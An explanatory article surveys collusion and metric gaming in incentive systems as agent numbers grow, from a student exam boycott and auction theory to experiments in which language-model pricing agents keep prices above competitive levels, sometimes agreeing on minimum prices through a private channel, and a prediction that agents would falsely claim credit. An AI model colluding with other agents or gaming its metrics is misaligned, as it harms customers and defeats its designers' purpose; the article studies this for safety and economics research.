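# Collusion and metric gaming in incentive-driven multi-agent systems as the number of agents grows

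## What happens to a fixed incentive when more agents join

An incentive structure is a rule that turns agents' actions, or measurements of those actions, into reward. An agent is anything that chooses its actions under such a rule, such as a person, a trading bot, a learning algorithm or a language model. Exam grading, sales commissions and auctions are examples of incentive structures, as is the scoring that developers use to train AI systems. A designer may test a rule on a few agents and then leave it fixed while many more join, often of other kinds. Economists have long studied whether the rule still produces the behaviour the designer wanted, and AI safety researchers have taken up the question more recently.

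Peter Fröhlich, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, used to grade final exams against the best score in the class. The top scorer got an A, and everyone else's grade depended on how close they came. In December 2012, the students in three of his courses realised that if nobody sat the exam, they would all tie for the best score with zero. They organised a boycott through Facebook, email and a shared spreadsheet, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Johns Hopkins students boycott final exam so everyone gets an A*. They stood outside the exam room, ready to go in if anyone else did, according to *Students boycott final to challenge professors grading policy and get As* (2013). Nobody went in, and every student got an A. Fröhlich took it well, judging by his remarks in Boing Boing's *Students get class-wide As by boycotting test, solving Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). The College Fix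 reported that he later changed his grading policy.

A student who stayed away alone would have scored zero and been graded against her classmates' real marks. The rule therefore deterred students from staying away individually, but it failed when they all stayed away together.

Collusion means that two or more agents, called a coalition, coordinate to gain at the expense of the system's purpose. Fröhlich's students colluded by this definition, though they did so openly. Collusion is tacit when agents reach the same result by reacting to one another's actions, without messages or an agreement. Metric gaming means raising a measured score without producing what the designer wanted the score to measure. One agent can do this alone, for instance by memorising last year's answers. The students' boycott was both collusion and metric gaming, since they coordinated to raise their grades and nobody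 showed any knowledge of programming.

Many incentive structures also depend on a curator, the person or system that selects, rates or ranks other agents' contributions and so decides who gets the reward. Curators include peer reviewers, voters and the ranking algorithms of online platforms. Curator manipulation means winning reward by influencing, buying or becoming the curator instead of contributing better work, as when a student bribes the marker. The Johns Hopkins students exploited the grading scale without influencing the marker.

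*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures a little differently, by what the designer wants and how far the agents' goals agree. If the designer wants cooperation and the agents share a goal but still fail, the failure is miscoordination. In one of the report's experiments, researchers trained one driving model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for the untrained versions. If the agents' goals differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them, as when fishing fleets empty a sea, the failure is conflict. If the designer wants competition and the agents cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion. A grading curve relies on competition between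 students, so the boycott counts as collusion. Metric gaming has no separate category. The report leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, and a single system can game a score.

Hammond and colleagues also doubt that the usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion, which depends on whether the parties communicate, will hold for AI agents. Two agents may coordinate without communicating because the same process shaped them both. It may also be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm.

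### Safe against one bidder, unsafe against two

An auction gives a numerical example of the difference between one agent and two. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the example of a bid of 10 against a bid of 8, where the winner pays 8. Suppose these are the bidders' true values. The high bidder's own bid decides whether she wins but doesn't affect what she pays. If she lowers it to 7, she loses an item she could have bought for 8, and with it a profit of 2. If she raises it to 12, nothing changes unless a rival bids between 10 and 12, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding her true value is therefore best whatever the others do. Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible, in this case for individual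 bidders.

If the two bidders talk beforehand, they can agree that the one with value 8 will stay away. The other then bids alone and, if the seller has set no minimum price, pays nothing. The bidders' combined profit rises from 2 to 10, and the seller loses 8. If she gives the other bidder 4, she ends up with 6 instead of 2, and he ends up with 4 instead of nothing. A rule is coalition incentive-compatible if no group can raise its combined profit in this way. The second-price auction is not coalition incentive-compatible, because a group of two can do so.

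The pact holds even though he could take the money and bid anyway. She still bids her full 10, so he could win only by paying 10 for something worth 8 to him. The pricing rule that gives a lone bidder a reason to bid honestly therefore also removes his temptation to cheat on the pact. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, prove a general version of this. In their construction, each member of a bidding ring reports a value to an organiser, the member with the highest report makes a payment, and all members share the proceeds. The payments make it best for members to report honestly, and nobody has to control how they bid. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, a ring without that control cannot suppress all rivalry among its members. To profit from the pact, she would have to lower her bid, say to 1, and her partner could then take the item for 2.

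Even the guarantee for individual bidders assumes that each one has worked out her best bid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work by Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) on automated bidders that adjust to one another in second-price auctions. These bidders can fail to settle on bidding their true values, so the auction can stop being truthful even without a coalition.

Economists have also looked for rules that hold against coalitions. The second-price auction is one of a family of rules called Groves mechanisms. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that every rule in this family is vulnerable to collusion, even if only one coalition can form, though they also describe a sense in which such rules are somewhat robust. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, studied agents whose private information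 is a single number, such as the value of an item. They found that if no coalition can gain by colluding, even when its members can pay each other, the rule must essentially be a set of take-it-or-leave-it prices that the seller fixes in advance. For example, a software company that posts a price of 7 per copy collects 7 from each of two customers who value it at 10 and 8, whatever they agree between themselves. But the company has to choose the price without learning from their bids, and if it chooses 11, it sells nothing.

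Goldberg and Hartline get better auctions by requiring protection against collusion only with high probability. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024), a study of blockchain transaction fees, weakens the requirement differently. It counts a collusive plan as a threat only if every participant would want to join and would have no reason to cheat the others. With a single bidder, the rules that meet this requirement are again posted prices, as long as the price is not too high. This severely limits design, since most incentive structures need information from the agents and a posted price collects very little.

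The pair's expected gain falls sharply as bidders join. Two bidders out of N can lower the price only if they hold the two highest values. If they hold the highest and the fifth-highest, an outsider's bid still sets the price. There are N(N-1)/2 possible pairs, so with ten bidders a random pair has a 1 in 45 chance of holding the top two values. Even then, the price drops only to the third-highest value. If values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the second-highest and third-highest is 1/(N+1). A random pair's expected gain is therefore about 0.33 with two bidders and about 0.002 with ten.

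That calculation makes the auction look more resistant to collusion than it is, for two reasons. First, experienced bidders do not pair up at random, and the two who would bid the most may know that they are the top two. Second, a ring can grow with the auction. The chance that k random bidders out of N include both of the top two is k(k-1)/(N(N-1)), so a ring of half the bidders has a 22% chance when N is 10 and a 25% chance when N is 100. A ring of all the bidders pays only the seller's minimum price, however many bidders there are.

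Adding bidders can reduce the seller's revenue even when all of them are honest. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two radio-spectrum licences under a multi-item version of the second-price rule, in which each winner pays what his presence costs the other bidders. Bidder 1 wants both licences or nothing and would pay $2 billion for the pair. Bidder 2 would pay $2 billion for one licence. With only these two, the seller earns $2 billion. Then a third bidder joins who would also pay $2 billion for one licence. Bidders 2 and 3 now win a licence each, and each pays zero because the other bidders would get licences worth $2 billion to them with or without him.

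Collusion makes the problem worse. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each, so that honest bids would lose. If both bid $2 billion, they win and pay nothing. A single company can do the same by bidding under two names. Accounts that one owner runs but presents as independent are called sybils, and because of them the number of accounts may be a poor guide to the number of owners. These problems depend on bidder 1 wanting only the pair. If bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for each licence separately, the seller earns $2 billion in the original example, and neither collusion nor bidding under two names works.

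### Shares, pairs and flaws

Auctions are a special case, but some of the arithmetic of group size applies to almost any fixed rule.

| | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's part of an equally shared reward | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Possible pairs of agents | 1 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Chance that at least one agent finds a flaw, at 1% each | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| Chance that a boycott needing everyone holds, if each agent breaks it with a 1% chance | 98% | 90% | 37% |

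When agents split a shared reward equally, each agent's return on its own work shrinks as the group grows. An agent whose work adds 100 to the pot gets back 100/N. If the work costs the agent 20, it comes out ahead in a group of four, but in a group of six or more it does better to let the others work, which Hammond and colleagues would class as conflict. Agents also have less reason to police each other, because an agent that exposes a cheat bears the trouble alone and shares the benefit. However, the incentive to inflate the group's score shrinks too, since an agent that does so keeps only 1/N of the gain.

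A designer can avoid dilution by rewarding each agent for its own contribution, but then someone has to measure contributions. Anderson (2026) warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that AI agents trained this way would have reason to claim credit falsely and to hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. This is plausible, but he predicts it from the incentives rather than from an experiment.

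The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so an overseer who checks pairs one at a time has 110 times as much work. How many of those pairs can profit from colluding depends on the incentive rule. In the second-price auction, only one pair can profit, however many agents bid. If any two agents can raise each other's scores by praising each other, all 4,950 pairs can profit. Allowing larger coalitions adds far more possibilities. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and a hundred agents can form about 10^30.

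If each agent independently has a chance p of discovering a way to game the metric, the probability that at least one of N agents finds it is 1-(1-p)^N. When p is 1%, this probability is about 10% for ten agents and 63% for a hundred. Agents in a large deployment will therefore probably find a loophole that agents in a small trial would probably miss.

The 63% figure holds only if the agents search independently, and copies of one model do not. In the extreme case, a hundred copies that behave identically have the same 1% chance of finding the flaw as a single copy, but if one finds it, they all do. The average number of finders is one in both cases. The designer should expect frequent, small-scale gaming from independent agents, but a long period without gaming from identical copies, possibly followed by all of them gaming at once. Real copies fall in between, since their instructions and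 surroundings differ.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that agents may fail in the same ways because few organisations can afford to build leading models, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar ones. Anderson argues that when one instance of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, others are likely to do the same. Agents that run different models should search more independently, which makes it more likely that at least one finds a flaw and less likely that all of them exploit it, unless the finder tells the rest.

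By the same formula, adding agents can also protect the designer. A boycott that needs everyone fails if one agent breaks it. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of doing so, a hundred agents hold out only 37% of the time. The Johns Hopkins students reduced this risk by watching the door. Identical copies of a model would face little of this risk, because if one kept to the pact, the others would too.

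These effects pull in different directions, and theory alone cannot establish which is strongest, because the formulas take as given the things that are hardest to know in advance, such as how easily an agent finds a flaw, how alike the agents are, and whether potential partners can find and trust each other. Prediction is harder still when agents learn from one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites theoretical work in which chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, although it reports no known case among leading AI systems as of early 2025. Testing agents one at a time is not enough either, since, as Anderson points out, a group can lack a safety property that every one of its members has. The effect of group size has to be measured under a particular rule, and pricing is a convenient place to begin because experimenters can add sellers to a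 two-seller market and observe how the price changes.

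## Two to eight sellers told to maximise profit

In the repeated pricing game, two or more sellers set their prices at the same time, and customers then decide where to buy. After each round, each seller learns how much it sold and, in most versions, what its rivals charged. The game may run for hundreds of rounds. Each seller keeps its own profit, which should push prices down towards cost, because a seller can win customers by charging slightly less than the others.

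Suppose two sellers offer the same product at $2, and it costs each of them $1 to make. If the game had only one round, either could charge $1.99 and take the whole market. The other would then do better at $1.98, and so on until the price was barely above $1. In a longer game, a seller also has to consider how the rival will respond. If a cut to $1.99 starts a price war, the seller may gain one good day and lose months of sales at $2, so both may keep the price at $2. They can do this without communicating or agreeing, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that American competition law has long worked by banning backroom deals, but these sellers can keep prices high without making one.

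### How patient the sellers must be

Let M be the profit per round that a monopolist would earn, and suppose that N identical sellers share it equally by all charging the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost all of M for one round. The others then drop their prices to cost for good, and nobody earns anything. Whether the cut pays depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds, which economists express as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, a dollar in the next round counts as 90 cents now, and a dollar in the round after that as 81 cents. An income of M/N in every round is then worth (M/N)/(1-δ) in total. Colluding pays at least as well as cheating if

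(M/N)/(1-δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 - 1/N.

The lowest δ that satisfies this condition, called the critical discount factor, is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. If the monopoly profit is $100 and five sellers have a δ of 0.8, each can undercut the others and take $100 once, or keep colluding and take $20 per round, which is also worth $20/0.2 = $100. A sixth seller would make undercutting more profitable than colluding, because each share would fall to $16.67 while the gain from undercutting stayed at $100.

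The number of sellers matters less if they can react quickly. A δ of 0.8 per year is equivalent to about 0.9994 per day. By the formula, at most five sellers with this δ can collude if they take a year to answer a price cut, but about 1,600 can if they answer the next day. Sellers whose software changes prices daily could therefore sustain much larger coalitions than sellers who set prices in a yearly catalogue.

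The formula assumes that sellers notice every price cut and never forgive one. It also does not predict whether they will collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the theory of repeated games describes which prices sellers could sustain but does not predict which price a particular learning process will reach. Sellers who cannot talk still have to settle on one of many possible prices, and only experiments can show how well they do this.

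### People, learning algorithms and the first language models

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets of two, three, four and five firms run by human subjects, who chose how much to produce. The price fell as total output rose, so colluding meant producing less. They found some collusion with two firms, but three tended to produce the competitive amount, and four or five never colluded. More time does not seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds and found that two firms slowly came to collude, while no market of four did so permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several other experiments in which smaller markets colluded more, including two without communication.

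Calvano and colleagues (2020) replaced the people with Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that records the profit each price has led to and gradually favours the best. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes how these algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Prices also stayed high when the number of firms changed, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025).

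Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a collusion index based on profit:

(average profit - competitive profit) / (monopoly profit - competitive profit).

The index is 0 if sellers earn what they would by competing and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms would. If sellers price above the monopoly level, they lose so many customers that the index falls.

Pricing software at real petrol stations in Germany raised margins only where all local competitors used it, according to Keppo and colleagues' summary of Assad and colleagues (2024). If the software simply set prices more skilfully, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained, so the finding suggests that the software reduced competition between stations.

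Q-learning is awkward for a real shop to use because it needs a long and costly training period. Fish and colleagues therefore used GPT-4, which needs no extra training. They placed it in a market designed by Calvano and colleagues, in which customers regard the products as similar but not identical, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. Each product costs $1. Two competing sellers would charge $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge $1.92. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, as well as its notes from the previous round. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was a computer.

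Fish and colleagues ran 21 games of 300 rounds with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Sellers whose prompt repeated the importance of profit earned close to the monopoly profit. Sellers told instead that pricing below the competitor usually sells more charged an average of $1.69, with a collusion index of about 0.55. When the researchers repeated the profit-focused version in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was $1.79 and the index about 0.43.

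### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues kept this market and added sellers. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model they could run on their own machines. In each round, a seller's prompt contained an instruction to maximise discounted profit, the round number, the number of sellers, the seller's cost of $1 and a discount factor. It also contained up to 100 rounds of past prices, the seller's own sales and profits, and the pricing plan the seller had written last time. The prompt did not include the demand formula or the length of the game. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds if that never happened. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

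Two sellers with a δ of 0, who should care only about the current round, settled at the competitive price of $1.47. With a δ of 0.95, two sellers settled at $1.80, 22% higher. The first three rows of the table give the results for two to five sellers with a δ of 0.95. The other rows follow from the demand formula, assuming all sellers charge the price in the first row.

| | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers |
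|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final price | $1.80 | $2.00 | $1.63 | $1.51 |
| Average rounds until the run ended | 195 | 208 | 542 | 1,000 (never settled) |
| Reported rise above $1.47 | 22% | 36% | 11% | 3% |
| Competitive price for this number of sellers | $1.47 | $1.37 | $1.33 | $1.31 |
| Rise above that price | 22% | 46% | 23% | 15% |
| Monopoly price for this number of sellers | $1.92 | $2.00 | $2.05 | $2.10 |
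| Collusion index | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Critical discount factor at the monopoly price | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion weakens with four sellers and fails to emerge with five, as classical theory predicts. The decline is convincing, but the reported percentages overstate it because the paper compares every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31, so even the five-seller markets ended roughly 15% above it.

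Two other choices make the largest group look more competitive. The figure reported for five sellers is the lowest price in the final round, while those for smaller groups are averages. The rule for ending a run also becomes stricter as sellers join, because a stray price from any one seller restarts the count of 100 rounds. The researchers did not test five sellers with a δ of 0, so it is unclear whether this model would find the competitive price of $1.31 even with no reason to collude.

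The last row of the table gives the critical discount factor if a cheat picks its most profitable price and the others respond by competing permanently. The values are lower than 1-1/N because a cheat in this market cannot take every customer. Even with five sellers the threshold is 0.62, far below the 0.95 in the prompt, so five sellers could have sustained the monopoly price if they had reached it. This suggests that the obstacle was reaching that price, not impatience. The sellers' written explanations fit this reading, since sellers in groups of five focused on tracking everyone's prices and avoiding a race to the bottom. The researchers acknowledge, however, that such explanations may not reveal what determined the price.

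### Why three sellers charged more than two

The price increase from $1.80 to $2.00 is odd, since a third seller should make collusion harder. Part of the increase comes from the demand formula. Each new seller adds a variety of the product, so fewer customers leave without buying, and a monopolist that owned all the varieties could charge more. The monopoly price rises from $1.92 with two sellers to $2.00 with three, which would explain 8 of the 20 cents.

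The other 12 cents arise because the two sellers stopped short of their monopoly price, while the three sellers reached theirs of $2.00 exactly. The three may have settled on $2.00 because it is a round number. Sellers who cannot talk need a price that each expects the others to choose, and a round number is an obvious candidate. One of the three explained that it was staying at $2.00 because this matched its competitors' prices. If the round number is the reason, we can learn little from the three-seller result about how group size affects collusion in general.

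Multiplying all prices and costs by a constant would test this. Fish and colleagues used factors of 1, 3.2 or 10 in their experiments, in case the models were sensitive to units. With a factor of 3.2, the monopoly price for three sellers would be $6.40. Sellers searching for profit should still find that price, while sellers that favour round numbers might stop at $6.00 or $6.50.

### Sellers that differ

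Keppo and colleagues also tested four kinds of inequality between two sellers. In one, a seller had a δ of 0.95 and the other a δ of 0, and prices settled at $1.62, 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for equal sellers. A seller with a δ of 0 gives no weight to future profit, so the threat of a price war should not stop it from making any profitable cut. In a typical run, the patient seller stayed near $1.65 and the impatient one charged about $1.60. The impatient seller's most profitable response to $1.65 was about $1.55, but charging $1.60 instead reduced its profit by only about 1%.

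In the second variation, one seller could not see the other's past prices, and the average price came to $1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. In the paper's theory, the threat of punishment weakens if a rival notices a price cut only some of the time. In the two-seller market, the critical discount factor at the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to 0.56 if the rival catches half of all cuts, and to 0.87 if it catches one in ten. The seller without price data could still notice a rival's cut through a fall in its own sales. In the run described in the paper, it stayed at $1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise the price, and the rival then undercut it at $1.55.

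Replacing one language model with a Q-learning seller also lowered prices, to 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% if it continued. The Q-learner kept jumping between prices while the language model tried to hold its own price steady. Keppo and colleagues suggest that encouraging a variety of algorithms could protect customers. But prices never settled in these pairings, so both figures are again the lowest price in the final round. The researchers had also trained the Q-learners against one another until their choices stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, and 1,000 rounds may be too few for them to adjust to a new partner.

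Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly affected the price, which ended 21% above the competitive level. The sellers took longer to settle, 458 rounds instead of 195, because the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented for a long time before following it. Differences between sellers therefore do not always help customers. The next section covers sellers built on models from different companies.

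### Anthropic's three to eight sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger groups that had much less trouble coordinating prices. The researchers placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The researchers then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

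The private channel is enough to explain the quick agreement, since sellers can use it to agree on a price. (The section on Vending-Bench Arena covers negotiated cartels further.) It cannot explain the result when sellers had no way to exchange messages. That result seems to contradict the trouble that Keppo and colleagues' five sellers had.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of collusion. Anthropic treats price-matching as collusion but does not report the price the agents matched. Sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete fully, so matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. Keppo and colleagues required 100 rounds of nearly equal prices, and by this standard their five sellers did not collude, even though they charged well above the competitive price. If both teams had reported the collusion index, their results might look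 more alike.

Even so, matching can push prices up. In one of Bichler and colleagues' demonstrations, a language model faced a program that raised its price by one step after every round with a sale and lowered it after every round without one. The model copied the program's price from the third round on. Equal prices split the customers between them, so the program always made a sale and kept raising its price. Both reached the highest permitted price in round 21 and stayed there.

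Whether sellers can see each other's prices also matters a great deal, at least with two sellers. Bichler and colleagues compared language-model sellers that saw their rival's full price history with others that saw only summaries or none of it. Hiding the prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change they tried, although individual runs varied widely. But Keppo and colleagues' groups of five sellers could see all past prices, just as Anthropic's agents could see the board. Visibility would explain the difference only if the board let agents respond before customers bought, which would leave a seller that undercut the others almost no time to profit.

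The choice of model may matter more. Keppo and colleagues repeated their two-seller test with GPT-5-mini, and prices ended 57% above the competitive level instead of 22%. They did not try this model in larger groups. Five is not a general limit for language models, however. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, as Huck and colleagues' human subjects had. In all three runs, the four largest firms produced less than the competitive amount, and all five profited from the higher price.

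The type of product is a less likely explanation. If Anthropic's sellers offered identical goods, undercutting would have been more tempting than in the other market, and eight sellers would have needed a δ of at least 0.875. Bichler and colleagues found that language models charged less when goods were identical, but still more than the competitive price.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that the models and the standards for collusion both differed. Anthropic does not name the model it used in the pricing game, say how many runs it made or report results separately for groups of three and groups of eight. Its test shows that up to eight agents can agree on prices when they have a private channel, but not how much harder this becomes as the group grows.

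### Strategy or poor search

Sellers can charge high prices without colluding, because they may have stopped experimenting before finding out that a lower price would earn more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how sellers would react to a price cut, which an index of prices or profits cannot show. For example, two sellers who both charge $1.80 form a cartel only if one would punish the other for charging less.

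UCB, a standard learning algorithm, chooses prices that have earned high profits or that it has seldom tried, and it learns only from its own profit. When Bichler and colleagues let two copies compete, prices were still 93% of the way from cost to the highest permitted price after ten million rounds. Neither copy used the other's price, so neither could have recognised undercutting and deliberately punished it.

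The GPT-5-mini results also look more like poor search than successful collusion. The two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, and lost so many customers that their collusion index was only about 0.14. When one seller had a δ of 0, the average price fell to $2.00. If both sellers charged about that much, their index would be roughly 0.96. That would put them closer to the monopoly profit than the two patient sellers, although Keppo and colleagues present the lower price as a sign of weaker collusion. Two sellers with a δ of 0 charged $1.05, barely above cost and well below the competitive price of $1.47.

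Other models did better when researchers directly tested how well they search for the best price. Fish and colleagues first made GPT-4 the only seller in a market, and in all three runs it found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds. In a similar test by Keppo and colleagues, the DeepSeek model came within 1% of the monopoly price. A market with a rival is harder to learn because the best price changes whenever the rival's price does. But in the two-seller market at $1.80, a seller could have raised its profit for the round by 11% by cutting its price to about $1.61. A model that can find the monopoly price by experimenting should be able to notice a gain of that size.

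Poor search also does not easily explain why patience affects prices. The same DeepSeek model, in the same market, settled at $1.47 with a δ of 0 and at $1.80 with a δ of 0.95. But the wording of instructions about patience can have unexpected effects. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before.

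Fish and colleagues also tested whether a seller's worries about price wars affect the price it sets. They returned to points in finished games, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the seller choose its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the plans in a seller's notes affect its prices, but it does not show that a price war would follow a price cut.

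Their evidence of retaliation is weaker. With the profit-focused prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, and the effect then faded. By a rough calculation from the demand formula, a response of this size would cost a seller only about a third of what it gained by undercutting the monopoly price for one round. The 1-cent estimate comes mostly from small movements in fairly stable prices, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But when one seller had the profit-focused prompt and the other had the prompt about selling more, the second seller charged less and earned more. Bichler and colleagues saw something similar when an algorithm kept its price one or two steps below a language model's. The algorithm earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds, and the language model gave up its high price only after about 200.

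These sellers seem to avoid price wars more reliably than they punish cheats. Collusion on that basis would be fragile in a larger group, because each additional seller might try undercutting and find it profitable. Lower prices in larger groups therefore cannot distinguish collusion from poor search, since both explanations predict them. Hiding rivals' prices is more informative, because sellers that had merely stopped experimenting should have no reason to charge less when they cannot see those prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments they did charge less, so at least some of the high price depended on sellers seeing their rivals' prices.

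## Markets where the sellers run different models

The sellers in most of these experiments competed against copies of themselves. Real shops may buy their pricing software from different companies, and many people assume that this variety protects customers. Sellers who cannot communicate can more easily settle on a price, and guess how rivals would react to a price cut, if they all make decisions the same way. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) argues that competing firms have an incentive to choose models whose outputs are highly correlated, and that this raises prices.

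Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, make the case for variety mathematically. In their model, N sellers offer the same product, the cheapest seller wins all the customers, and prices run from 0 (cost) to 1. The sellers' strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that none of them could earn more by switching to another. One seller then switches anyway to a no-regret strategy, which over many rounds earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. If that seller had been earning no more than the median, the average market price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N. This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four and 0.33 with ten.

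The proof is short if the seller earns at most an equal share, 1/N. If it switched to a fixed price p, it would earn p times the fraction of rounds in which every rival charges more than p. In equilibrium, switching would gain it almost nothing, so this amount is at most about 1/N. The rivals therefore all charge more than p at once in at most about 1/(Np) of the rounds. Adding up this bound over all values of p gives the limit.

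The protection grows with the number of sellers, but it depends on the others keeping their old strategies when one seller switches. Collina and colleagues also show that if the others can adapt to the switch, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are. Language models that see their rivals' prices may well adapt.

Running different models could also make collusion easier. If one model tends to hold a high price and another tends to follow, the pair may charge more than two followers would. Keppo and colleagues' large and small DeepSeek models behaved roughly like this. Bichler and colleagues produced a similar pattern by changing the software around the models, pairing a seller that saw all past prices with a rival that saw only a summary of its own results. The better-informed seller set a high price, and its rival learned how far below it to stay. Occasionally the better-informed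 seller cut its price briefly to win customers, or raised it back to the maximum.

### Four models in eleven markets

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested these arguments by placing four sellers in the logit-demand market that Keppo and colleagues used. The sellers ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, the companies' cheapest models. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available.

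Four of the markets had four copies of one model, six had two copies each of two models, and one had one copy of each of the four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. The sellers could not communicate. They saw the last 20 rounds of prices, their own sales and profits, and a short plan and insight from the round before. The prompt, a shortened version of one by Fish and colleagues, told them to maximise long-run profit.

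Every seller had the same incentive to undercut. At the monopoly price of $2.05, each earns about 20 cents per potential customer in every round. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others keep theirs at $2.05 earns 34 cents. If the others then compete permanently, it earns 8 cents in each later round. The cut gains 14 cents once and costs 12 cents per round afterwards, so the critical discount factor is (0.34 - 0.20)/(0.34 - 0.08), or about 0.54. Lee chose $1.50 as an example. A cut to about $1.60 earns slightly more, 35.5 cents, which gives the 0.56 in the previous section's table. Lee's prompt didn't specify a discount factor, but sellers told to maximise their total profit should value future profit far more than these thresholds require.

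Profits nevertheless differed widely among the markets where every seller ran the same model. Claude sellers captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Replacing four Claude sellers with four DeepSeek sellers lowered the collusion index by 0.55, as much as increasing the number of sellers from two to five did in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

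The GPT sellers earned little because they charged too much. Their average price was $2.62, and in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20. If all four sellers charge $3.00, only 7% of customers buy, compared with 76% at the monopoly price and 98% at the competitive price of $1.33. At $3.00, each seller earns about 3 cents, less than half of what it would earn at the competitive price. According to Lee, the GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Keppo and colleagues' two GPT-5-mini sellers had also priced above the monopoly level.

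Four Gemini markets ended far above the monopoly price as well. Lee writes that prices in all four stayed at $3.00, but also counts 18 of the 20 Gemini markets as earning well above the competitive profit. These statements conflict, because sellers who all charge $3.00 earn less than the competitive profit, so at most 16 markets could have earned more than it.

### What mixing did to profits and prices

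The table compares each mixed market with the average of the uniform markets for the same models. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Uniform average | Price | Uniform average | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | – | $2.29 | – | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | – | $1.91 | – | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | $1.51 | – | 14 of 20 |
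| 4 GPT | -0.15 | – | $2.62 | – | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $2.08 | $2.10 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $1.82 | $1.90 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $1.56 | $1.71 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.06 | $2.46 | 1 of 20 |
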